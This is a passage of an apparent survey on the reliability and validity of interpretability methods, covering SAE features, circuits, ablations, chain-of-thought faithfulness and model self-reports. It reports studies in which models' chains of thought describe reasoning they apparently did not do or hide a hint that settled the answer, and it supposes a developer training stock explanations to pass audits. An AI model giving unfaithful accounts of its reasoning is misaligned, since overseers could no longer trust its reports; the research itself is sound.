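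Many unstable features may be alternative descriptions of the same structure. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might divide up one region of a model's activations along different directions. The evidence for this is that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of the others well.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs, while the other 80 nearly always did. But the artificial case is much more extreme than GPT-2. The plane takes up 2 of the 32 dimensions, or 6%, whereas the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively spanned 59% to 65% of the dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. SAEs have less room to differ in a region that covers most of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues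 also say that the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

A further experiment shows why interpretability scores can't replace a test of stability. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights had few features in common, but some feature descriptions still received high detection scores. A language model can find a plausible pattern in the texts that activate a feature even when the network being explained has learned nothing.

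### Circuits as estimates

A circuit can also change with the data used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes circuit discovery as an estimate based on a sample. Researchers change the activations of each network component on a set of inputs, score the component's importance on each input, and average the scores. They then apply a selection rule, such as keeping every component whose average is above a threshold. The circuit therefore depends on the sampled inputs, how the researchers change the activations, and the selection rule, as well as the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that published circuits seldom come with an estimate of uncertainty.

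Selecting components by a threshold can turn a small error in a score into a visible change in the circuit. Suppose the rule keeps every component with an importance above 0.10, and an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. A component with a true importance of 0.20 will almost always be included. One with a true importance of 0.11 will be included in about 69% of samples, so two researchers with different prompts will disagree about it 43% of the time. With 400 prompts each, they would still disagree 27% of the time. If one of them instead set the threshold at 0.12, that researcher would usually leave the component out, however many prompts they used.

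The importance scores can have a high ICC even if components near the threshold enter the circuit on some samples of prompts and not others. Most components of a large network contribute almost nothing to a given task, and the few that matter stand out clearly. These large differences are easy to reproduce and can raise the ICC, as the blank background of a saliency map does. A researcher can measure the instability directly by finding the circuit again on several samples of prompts and counting how often each component is included.

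### Ablations have a reliability too

Researchers often use interventions as the standard for judging other explanations, because they can change the model's input or activations and measure what happens. But interventions often involve random choices, so their results also vary when they are rerun.

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured this variation in two models that use ultrasound video of the heart to estimate what fraction of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To test whether a model relied on the ventricle, Han and Kim replaced that part of the image with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. As a control, they also replaced an area of equal size away from the ventricle. A video's score was the change in the model's estimate when the ventricle was replaced minus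 the change when the control area was replaced.

The replacement pixels and the position of the control area were random, so another attempt would give a different score. Han and Kim ran two independent batches of three attempts on each video. The covariance between the batches estimates the true-score variance, and dividing it by the variance of the combined average gives the reliability. The reliability was 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98 in three sets of conditions.

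These figures are for the average of six attempts. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single attempt would have a reliability of about 0.60, 0.79 and 0.90. A researcher who replaces the region only once per video and checks a saliency map against the result could therefore be using a fairly noisy criterion.

A reliable ablation can still give opposite results depending on its design. Experts had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each video, so a natural test is to replace it in just those two. For one of the models, VideoMAE, this changed the estimate no more than replacing the control area did (a ratio of 0.95), which suggests that the model doesn't use the ventricle. When Han and Kim replaced it in all 32 frames, the estimate changed twice as much as with the control. The model could evidently make up for the loss of two frames by using the other 30. Repeating either design would only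 make that design's result more precise. The number of frames replaced is therefore a fixed facet, and any claim about whether the model uses the ventricle has to specify it.

Han and Kim also trained VideoMAE with three random seeds to compare the stability of two ways of evaluating saliency maps. The usual score measures how much of the map's highlighted area falls on the ventricle. Their proposed score measures whether this overlap is higher on videos where the model depends more on the ventricle, according to the ablation. Across seeds, the usual score varied by 5.7% relative to its average and the proposed score by 0.7%, which they count in favour of their proposal.

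But the proposed score was between 0.51 and 0.52 in all three versions of VideoMAE, close to the 0.50 that guessing would give. If the overlap carries no information about which videos depend on the ventricle, the score will stay near 0.50 with any seed, so its stability is weak evidence of reliability. The second model, on which the score was 0.67, would have been a better test, but Han and Kim trained it with only one seed.

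## Can a reliable explanation still be wrong about the model?

An explanation score that hardly changes between reruns can be wrong every time, because systematic error is part of the true score and no reliability coefficient can detect it. To see how much harm it can do, we can split the true score into the quantity a researcher wants to know and a bias:

X = truth + bias + random error

A bias that differs between units affects correlations, unlike a constant bias such as the thermometer's two degrees. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly income influenced a loan decision by counting the sentences about income in each explanation, but the model writes more about income whenever the application lists a salary on its first page, whether or not the salary mattered. If the actual influence has a variance of 2, the bias 7 and the random error 1, and the three are uncorrelated, reliability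 is (2 + 7)/10 = 0.90. That reliability would allow a correlation of up to 0.95 with the actual influence, but the correlation is only √(2/10) = 0.45. Averaging ten explanations per application raises reliability to 0.99 but the correlation only to 0.47.

High reliability therefore allows a valid interpretation but does not guarantee one. To find the bias, a researcher has to do more than repeat the measurement, for example by changing a detail that should make no difference or using a second method.

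### Errors that repeat

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, changed a detail that should make no difference. Four commercial models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new requirement. With each action, the model had to describe its current state and rate how aversive it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, the model could also use a tool described as relieving "processing strain" by resetting the model to a neutral state, though the tool had no effect on the task. In other runs, a neutral tool for checking the system's status replaced it.

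After a model used the relief tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39), although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. All four models showed the drop. After the neutral tool, ratings fell by 0.08 points for GPT-5.1 and not at all for Claude Opus 4.5. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. In two of the four models, the effect still occurred when they were instructed to treat such language as cosmetic.

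If we read the ratings as reports of how the task is going, the drop is systematic error. The comparison with the neutral tool is less solid than the main result because Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each used that tool only about ten times, by our calculation from the published usage rates. The ratings also describe a state, not the reasons for an answer, and Szeider allows that the description may have changed some internal state that the models then reported accurately. Even then, the ratings would be a poor guide to progress on the task.

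Saliency maps can also be stable and misleading. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) asked whether such maps can reveal what makes an AI-generated picture look authentic to people. They froze six existing image networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict human ratings of authenticity. They trained ten versions of every add-on, with different random seeds and different divisions of the 1,367 images. For two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, maps made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, correlated at 0.99 across the ten versions.

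But these two networks had learned to predict image quality instead of authenticity. People's ratings of the two correlate at 0.84, so a network can predict authenticity by tracking quality. With quality held constant, the VGG predictions correlated with authenticity at only 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. A psychologist who used the VGG maps as a guide to what looks authentic would make the same mistake with all ten versions. The maps may still be accurate about the networks themselves, so whether they are wrong depends on what they are taken to show. Some of the 0.99 also comes from the design, because only the add-ons varied between versions.

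When the explanation is a chain of thought, the error can be in how people or models read it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a chain changed the probability that the model would reach its final answer. Before and after each step, they had the model write 50 continuations and counted how many ended in that answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made an error. The first time, the probability did not change. The second time, the model found a wrong sign and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader who relies on the wording would rate the two steps as equally important each time they read them.

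Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified. They asked language models to find these steps from the text alone, and measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if all the consequential steps are ranked first and about 0.02 if the ranking is random. Since 50 continuations give a noisy estimate, they also computed a ceiling by checking how well the estimates from half the continuations predicted the labels from the other half.

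The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the ceiling. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on chains that ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. On chains that ended in a correct answer, they reached 0.065 to 0.10, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64.

Noise in the measured importance can't explain the gap, because the ceiling already allows for it. Noise in the untrained judges might explain some of it, because each rating came from a single call. The trained judges calculate a score directly from the text, so rerunning one should return the same score. They are reliable in that narrow sense but still miss most of what mattered in correct solutions. They do better on wrong answers, perhaps partly because the consequential step in those chains is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

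A step that doesn't change the probability of the final answer can still be logically necessary. If the model would work out an intermediate result in every continuation anyway, writing it down doesn't make the final answer more likely. A judge who marks that step as important is using a different definition of importance from one based on probability.

Sometimes no step in a chain is consequential. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 accounts of everyday disputes, each of which had led most readers to blame its author. The model said the author was not to blame 95% of the time when given a hint to that effect, compared with 37% without the hint. A consequential step appeared in 15% of the chains written with the hint and 58% of those written without it. When the answer is settled before the reasoning starts, the model could give the same reasons on every rerun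 without revealing what settled it.

### Interpreting disagreement between methods

A second method can reveal a bias that repetition can't, but the two methods may also disagree because they are noisy. The reliability ceiling helps to separate these possibilities:

1. Measure the reliability of each method on the same units, and with the same number of replicates per score, as in the comparison.
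2. Calculate the ceiling, which is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.
3. Compare the observed correlation and its confidence interval with the ceiling.

Suppose two methods correlate at 0.30 across 50 prompts. The table shows what this correlation implies if the reliability of both methods is 0.30 or 0.90, treating these reliabilities as exact.

| Reliability of each method | Ceiling | Corrected correlation | 95% interval for the corrected correlation |
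|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.08 to above 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.59 |

In the first row, the observed correlation is as high as the ceiling allows, but the methods could measure exactly the same thing or have almost nothing in common. In the second row, even the top of the interval is far below 1, so the methods must differ in some stable way. Either they measure different properties or at least one of them is biased, and we can't determine which from this procedure. Agreement close to a high ceiling doesn't prove accuracy either, because two methods can share a bias.

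The saliency maps of Re Depaolini and Hasson contain an example of each situation. For every image, they averaged the ten maps from each network and correlated the averages between networks. These correlations were low to moderate with Grad-CAM and mostly low with LIME, which hides random patches of the image and records the effect. Noise from retraining the add-ons explains almost none of this disagreement. Single maps from the same network correlated at 0.78 or more with Grad-CAM and at 0.76 or more with LIME. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even 0.76 gives an average of ten maps a reliability of 0.97, which is high enough for averages from different networks to agree almost perfectly.

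A third method masks one small square of the image at a time. The maps it produced had correlations close to zero between networks, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Masking took so long that Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one version of each network here. They therefore couldn't measure how much a network's maps change between versions, so we can't say how much of the disagreement between networks is noise.

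Poor prediction by some networks does not explain why their maps disagreed. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the human ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63, but Barlow Twins captured more of what distinguishes authenticity from quality. If different networks use different parts of an image, their maps should differ. The disagreement is a problem only for someone who wants to use the maps to learn what people look at, because the answer then depends on which network they chose.

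*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports the reliabilities of both measures, so we can apply the whole procedure. The 25 language models answered 300 questionnaire items about their typical behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and Contreras derived five traits from these answers. To measure behaviour, 151 people rated 300 of the models' responses to ordinary user prompts on the same five traits.

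| Trait | Reliability of self-report | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Observed correlation (95% interval) | Published corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.76 | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.14 |
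| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.71 |

We calculated the ceilings from the two reliabilities. For verbosity, they give a corrected value of 0.74, slightly above the published one.

The clearest result is for guardedness, which covers caution and readiness to refuse. People's ratings of it were the most reliable, so a correlation of up to 0.76 was possible, but the upper end of the interval is 0.16. The models' descriptions of their own caution were very consistent but little related to how cautious people found them. For verbosity, the interval includes zero and extends above the highest correlation that reliability allows, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a perfect one. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

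The reliabilities for self-report are Cronbach's alphas, which treat the items of one questionnaire as replicates. Some of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four possible responses. When Contreras compared these with the direct statements on the same topics, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. With only five scenario items per topic, noise may have contributed. But if the claim is about how models describe themselves in general, format is a random facet, and an alpha of 0.94 greatly overstates the reliability. As Contreras acknowledges, the gap between self-report and behaviour might then partly reflect the difference between answering a questionnaire and chatting with a user.

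### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

When two reliable methods disagree, the multitrait-multimethod matrix can help explain why. Campbell and Fiske's design requires at least two traits and two methods, and the researcher correlates every pair of scores. In this invented example, the traits are the influence of income and the influence of credit history on loan decisions. The methods are counting sentences in the model's explanations and ablating each factor in its activations. The diagonal of the matrix shows each score's reliability.

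| | Income, explanation | Credit, explanation | Income, ablation | Credit, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, explanation | 0.85 | | | |
| Credit, explanation | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Income, ablation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | |
| Credit, ablation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the methods are valid, different measures of the same trait should correlate well, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Here those correlations are 0.30 and 0.25. Discriminant validity also requires measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the same method measures the different traits. The explanations fail this test because their scores for income and credit history correlate at 0.60, twice as strongly as the two measures of income's influence. Something other than influence must be raising or lowering both scores together. Length is an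 obvious candidate, because a longer explanation has more sentences about everything. The researcher could check this by dividing each count by the explanation's length and recalculating the matrix.

As a third method, the study of 25 models had a panel of language models rate the same behaviour. On average across the five traits, the panel's ratings correlated with people's at 0.51, but self-reports correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings and 0.13 with the panel's. For responsiveness, the tendency to engage and adapt to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's, even though the panel's and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. The panel and the self-reports may share a bias because language models produced both. The evidence for this is weak, as the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) before correcting for testing several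 traits. But a researcher who had checked the self-reports of responsiveness only against the panel would have concluded that they were fairly accurate.

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, collected the kind of data the matrix needs. At every turn of 40 conversations, he asked models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. He compared each rating with the output of a linear probe trained to detect the same state in the model's activations. The first version of the paper (March 2026) reported rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 in a small Llama model and presented the ratings as a useful way to track internal states.

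A revised version covering eight models reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Martorell found that asking for a rating changes the state the probe detects, and that the rating mostly reflects the state after the question. The rating is therefore systematically wrong as a measure of the model's state during the conversation.

The ratings also have poor discriminant validity. Ratings of different states at the same turn correlated at 0.23 on average, while the probes for those states correlated at −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. In six of the seven models used to study the effect of size, a rating was on average more closely related to the strongest of the other three probes than to its own. Choosing the strongest of three favours the other probes somewhat, but a rating specific to its own state should still have been most closely related to its own probe.

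A model's rating of its own state was also associated with its rating of the user's state (0.27 to 0.38), nearly as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). The ratings may reflect the general mood of the conversation, although the user and the assistant could really be in similar states.

When Martorell shifted the activations in the direction of a state, the rating moved as expected. A self-report can therefore depend causally on an internal state and still be a poor measure of it.

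We can't calculate a useful ceiling for these ratings. In the first version of the paper, the main score was the average of the possible digit ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit, which removes sampling randomness. But Martorell used only one wording for each state, so we can't tell from the data how much the ratings depend on the wording.

### Chains of thought against probes

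The procedure needs some adjusting when each method gives only a yes or a no. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared what three models wrote in their chains of thought with what probes detected in their activations. One task used two-step questions, such as who the mother of a certain person's spouse is. The chain of thought counted as a yes if it named the spouse, and the probe counted as a yes if it found the spouse's name in the activations. A second task used both methods to check whether the model had relied on a misleading hint, and a third used them to check whether the model had obtained the answer to a multiplication from its written working.

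Hong and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, which averages how well the chain matches the probe's yes labels and its no labels. The scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759. Macro F1 does not subtract the agreement expected by chance, so we calculated kappa from the published share of cases with each pair of labels. Kappa ranged from −0.04 to 0.52 and was no higher than 0.24 in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For example, Qwen3-8B's chains matched the probe on 81% of the hint questions, but kappa was only 0.17 because both methods usually gave a no label.

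Some of the disagreement must come from the probes, which were right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples. If the chains were always accurate and the probes did equally well on the test questions, the two would match in 83% to 91% of cases. They matched in 46% to 81%, so probe errors at that rate would not explain most of the disagreement.

Hong and colleagues call this accuracy high reliability, but in psychometric terms it is evidence of validity. Probes could give the same labels each time they are retrained and still make accurate chains count as unfaithful.

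In 54% of cases on the two-step questions, Gemma2-9B's chain named an intermediate person whom the probe did not detect. The probe almost never detected a person whom the chain left out. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model took a shortcut to the answer and that its chain described two-step reasoning it had not done. But a probe that was too strict would produce the same one-sided pattern, as with the lenient and strict judges of faithfulness. The probe was trained on one-step questions, so it may miss names that the model represents differently in two-step ones. Each task also tested for only one strategy. Testing for a second strategy on the same questions would allow a multitrait-multimethod comparison.

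### Do consistency requirements reward stock explanations?

If auditors demand consistent explanations, developers could train a model to give every applicant the same one. A reliability coefficient offers some protection, because it is undefined when every applicant gets the same score. But a developer could instead train the model to give one stock explanation to applicants below a certain salary and another to everyone else. These explanations would be perfectly reliable and could all be wrong, like the reasons given by the model that decided by postcode.

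A reliability figure should always come with a test of whether the explanations change when the model's computation changes. Ferrara (2026) ran such a test in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altering the activations of eight open models in some runs, altering nothing in matched sham runs, and asking the models whether their computation had changed. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every trial that could be scored, so its answers were perfectly consistent but contained no information about whether its activations had been altered.

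The other models did no better. Across all eight, the probability that an altered run received a higher detection score than a sham run was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. The information was available inside at least two of the models, where a probe detected the alteration with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. It was also possible to pass the test, since a model that Ferrara had trained to report such alterations classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly.

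These models had at most 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara notes that earlier experiments found that larger commercial models had some ability to detect alterations. Detecting an alteration is also different from explaining a decision, since a model might fail to detect a change in its computation and still give reasons that fit the new computation. To test explanations, a researcher should request them in the usual way and compare their content between altered and sham runs.

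Suppose a researcher blocks income's influence on the decisions of two loan models and compares their explanations with those from sham runs, which leave that influence intact. Income appears in 95% of the first model's explanations in both conditions. It appears in 85% of the second model's explanations in the sham runs, but in only 25% after the influence is blocked. The first model's explanations are more consistent, but only the second model's can be used to infer whether income affected the decision.

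The test needs some checks. Networks can compensate for a disabled component, so the researcher has to confirm that income stopped influencing the decision. If it didn't, the explanation should not have changed. An explanation might also change only because the decision changed. To rule this out, the researcher can compare cases in which the decision stayed the same, or ask a second model to explain the decision from the application and outcome alone. If the second model's explanations change just as much, the first model's explanations may not draw on its internal processing. Finally, the researcher should confirm that a random alteration that disrupts the model equally does not have the same effect on how often the model mentions income.

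Szeider's experiment tests the opposite requirement, that a change irrelevant to the task should not alter the report. A stock explanation easily passes that test but fails the one in which income is blocked. An explanation that varies at random may seem responsive until the researcher looks at the sham runs, where it also varies.

Training a model for consistency between its text and its internals doesn't have to produce stock explanations. Hong and colleagues rewarded models for agreement between their chains and the probes, then replaced numbers in the models' written working on multiplication problems with wrong ones. Among the cases where training had improved agreement, the wrong numbers changed the model's output 72% of the time, compared with 29% before training. The increase was smaller across the whole test set, as expected, because the first group was selected for its improvement.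 Still, the models had come to depend more on their written working, which would not happen if they had only learned a standard phrase.

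## What reliability should interpretability claims have to meet?

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how reliable a result must be before others depend on it. Some propose a minimum reliability coefficient. Others want researchers to disclose how they obtained a result so that readers can judge it. The required reliability could also depend on the decision the result will inform.

### Fixed cut-offs

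The best-known cut-offs come from *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition, he suggested a reliability of 0.70 for early research and 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions about individuals, he set a minimum of 0.90 and preferred 0.95. Researchers often cite 0.70 as his general standard, but he suggested it only for early research, where his 1967 edition had accepted 0.50 or 0.60. In a 2016 guideline, Terry Koo and Mae Li rated an intraclass correlation (ICC) as poor below 0.50, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.90 and excellent above 0.90. They advised applying these bands to the ICC's confidence interval, not just to the estimate.

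Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, applies a similar cut-off to claims that a particular circuit carries out a particular computation. Under *Measurement Validity*, it requires a score to have either a test-retest reliability of at least 0.7 between two independent sets of prompts or a 95% bootstrap interval no wider than 0.10. The bootstrap interval shows how much the score changes when it is recalculated on random resamples of the data. The framework lists no author or institution, so its thresholds can be judged only by the arguments it gives for them.

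Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for autointerpretability scores. A researcher reruns the scoring pipeline several times, varying one factor, by default the random draw of example texts. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of highest-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They advise treating a metric that fails either test with caution, or not using it to compare papers that score features in different ways. They consider passing a minimum condition, not proof of validity, and accept that a lower ICC can be adequate for some purposes. None of their four metrics would pass the default version, since the highest ICC across draws was 0.35.

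Fixed cut-offs have practical advantages. A reviewer can enforce them without redoing the analysis, and a researcher who obtains a reliability of 0.4 can't decide afterwards that 0.4 was enough. Even an arbitrary threshold makes people measure reliability, which few papers on circuits do.

### What the numbers imply

The table shows what several reliabilities mean in practice. The ceiling is the highest possible correlation between the score and a perfectly measured criterion. "Correct order" is the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen units also has the higher true score, if true scores and errors are normally distributed. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to a score with a single-replicate reliability of 0.35.

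| Reliability | True-score variance divided by error variance | Ceiling | Correct order | Replicates needed, starting from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 75% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.84 | 82% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 85% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.95 | 90% | 17 |

All of these figures change smoothly, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one cut-off over another. Mechanistic Validity justifies 0.7 by claiming that an instrument below it "contributes more noise than signal". By the framework's own formula, noise exceeds signal only below 0.5. At 0.7, the signal has more than twice the variance of the noise. A cut-off of 0.7 may still be a sensible convention, but it needs a different argument.

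The framework's two criteria also measure different things. A 95% interval with a width of 0.10 implies a standard error of about 0.026. If the true scores of different circuits have a standard deviation of 0.10, the reliability is then 0.94, but if their standard deviation is 0.02, it is only 0.38. Someone who wants to know how faithful one circuit is needs the interval, while someone who wants to rank circuits needs the reliability. Because the framework requires only one of the two, a researcher could pass by meeting the criterion that is irrelevant to the claim.

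A narrow interval also takes a lot of data. The framework's example is a faithfulness score of 0.87 from 50 prompts, with an interval of ±0.15. Narrowing that to ±0.05 would take about 450 prompts. The reporting protocol allows as few as five resampled sets of prompts, which is too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval, because the range of five random values covers on average only two-thirds of a distribution.

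Estimated reliabilities are uncertain too. With 30 circuits, a test-retest correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85, which overlaps three of Koo and Li's four bands. In a real example, van der Ben and colleagues changed the model that writes feature descriptions and found an ICC of 0.57 for the simulation score on Pythia-160M. That passes the Stability Check, but the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.73.

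The threshold for overlap is very lenient. If two lists of ten features come from a pool of 250, a single shared feature gives 2.6 times the overlap expected by chance. The lists would pass even though nine of the ten features differed.

For comparisons between SAE designs, however, the ICC threshold can be too strict. The detection score on Apertus-8B failed it across draws, but the score's average over all features barely changed, so the draw could hardly have changed which design scored higher. A researcher could test this by repeating the comparison on several draws and reporting how much the difference between the designs varies.

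### When a decision rests on one explanation

Averaging eight explanations per application would raise a reliability of 0.35 to 0.81. This helps a researcher who studies the averages, but not an auditor who has to judge a decision from one chain of thought. That auditor needs to know how far a single score might be from its true score, which the standard error of measurement (SEM) estimates:

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

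*Reliability* gives the example of a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either side of a model's score. The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both, so its interval is wider, about 4.5 points either side.

Suppose the number of sentences about income has a standard deviation of 2.5 across single explanations and a reliability of 0.35. The SEM is then 2.0 sentences, so an explanation with six sentences about income is compatible with a true score from about two to ten. If an auditor flags every application with a score above six, an application with a true score of five has a 31% chance of being flagged based on one explanation, assuming roughly normal errors. With the mean of eight explanations, the SEM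 is 0.7 and the chance falls to 8%.

Unlike reliability, the SEM does not depend on how much the units differ. In the earlier loan table, keeping only the two most similar prompts cut reliability from 0.84 to 0.40 but changed the SEM only from 0.87 to 0.71 sentences. The SEM is therefore easier to carry over to a new set of cases, provided the explanations vary as much from run to run as before.

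A single SEM can still hide differences in error between units. If the score records whether an explanation mentions income, its standard error is 0.3 for a prompt where 90% of runs mention it and 0.5 for one where half do. The auditor should estimate the error for cases near the threshold, where it is most likely to change the decision. *Reliability* describes a similar problem with benchmarks, which can be reliable overall but fail to distinguish the strongest models because they answer nearly every question correctly. The SEM also covers only random error, so a bias that affects every explanation will not widen the interval.

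### Lessons from brain imaging and psychology

Brain researchers have already found low reliability in a popular tool. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain, often while a person performs a task. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 90 experiments with 1,008 participants, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues found a mean ICC of 0.397. They also analysed two datasets covering 11 common tasks and found ICCs from 0.07 to 0.49 for the brain regions of interest. They concluded that these measures were unsuitable for studying differences between people or for finding biomarkers (biological measurements that indicate a person's condition or risk).

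This did not refute the finding that a task activates a certain region on average. Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that reliability depends on what researchers measure. Scores that combine signals from many parts of the brain can be much more reliable than the average activity of one region. By analogy, a low reliability coefficient for one of an interpretability tool's scores does not show that its other scores are unreliable.

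Hedge, Powell and Sumner, who described the "reliability paradox", retested people on seven classic psychological tasks and found reliabilities from 0 to 0.82. Many of these tasks would fail a cut-off of 0.7, although their average effects are among the easiest in psychology to reproduce. Rejecting those tasks would be a mistake if they were used to show average effects, but correct if they were used to compare individuals.

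In 2019, Jeffrey Rouder and Julia Haaf argued that a task has no single reliability, because the coefficient depends on how many trials the researcher averages. They recommended modelling the individual trials, which separates real differences between people from trial-to-trial noise. Interpretability researchers could similarly publish the score from every run, so that anyone could calculate the reliability of one run or of the average of ten.

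### Disclosure instead of cut-offs

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. A reliability cut-off might not have exposed the problem, because each study could have reproduced its own answer on every rerun.

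Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would record replications, negative results and criticisms of published work. Guidelines would come from that record and remain open to revision. As a precedent, they cite MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They want guidelines to be "Guides, not Doctrines", because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

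Under van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist, for example, researchers would report the corpus, how they selected example texts, how many independent draws they made, which model wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist omits the model that scores the descriptions, even though van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scorer can affect the results. It also omits the version of the ICC, so readers would not know whether a shift that affects all features counted as error.

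The conditions researchers should disclose depend on the method. *FlyHack* (2026) tests claims about a neural network whose connections follow the wiring of a fly's visual system. The circuits that preserved the network's behaviour varied with how the researchers represented the circuit and which trained copy they examined. The paper concludes that such claims should state the model family, intervention, representation and trained copy for which they hold. In generalizability theory, these are fixed facets, and naming them makes the claim narrower but more accurate.

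A list of conditions shows readers what might change a result, but they need measured variation to know by how much. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make stability one of five dimensions of evaluation. They ask researchers to repeat an analysis with different seeds, settings and paraphrases, and to report fragile findings as well as robust ones. They concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against evidence.

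Some measures of stability are not reliability coefficients, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean high reliability. For paraphrases, Barez and colleagues suggest dividing the variance of an intervention's effect across wordings by the mean squared effect, and subtracting the result from 1. If an effect averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2 across wordings, this gives 0.96. But if the average effects on different inputs have a standard deviation of only 1, the ICC for a single wording is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The component therefore matters under every wording, but one wording can't reliably identify the inputs on which it matters most.

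Mechanistic Validity combines numerical thresholds with disclosure. Its *Design Principles* rejects a single overall score because two circuits with the same score can have very different evidence behind them. A result that meets only the reliability criterion is labeled "Reliable; baseline gap not established". To establish the gap, a researcher must show that the method scores the circuit clearly higher than random vectors, and must also run the method on an untrained network as a further control. That control would expose a problem like the one Gerasimov and colleagues found, where SAE features from an untrained network still received some high interpretability scores.

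Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the framework to a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which move information between words, and it helps the model work out which of two people a sentence should name next. The case study rates the causal evidence only as "Causally suggestive". The evidence that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task is the strongest, and the evidence that they are specific to it and that nothing else explains the effect is the weakest. A single reliability coefficient would not convey the rating or these differences in strength.

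### Does causal identification matter more?

A deeper objection to reliability standards is that a repeatable result can support the wrong causal claim. A claim is identified if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with stated assumptions, would rule out the alternatives. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers often don't establish that their claims are identified, and that validating a claim does not do so.

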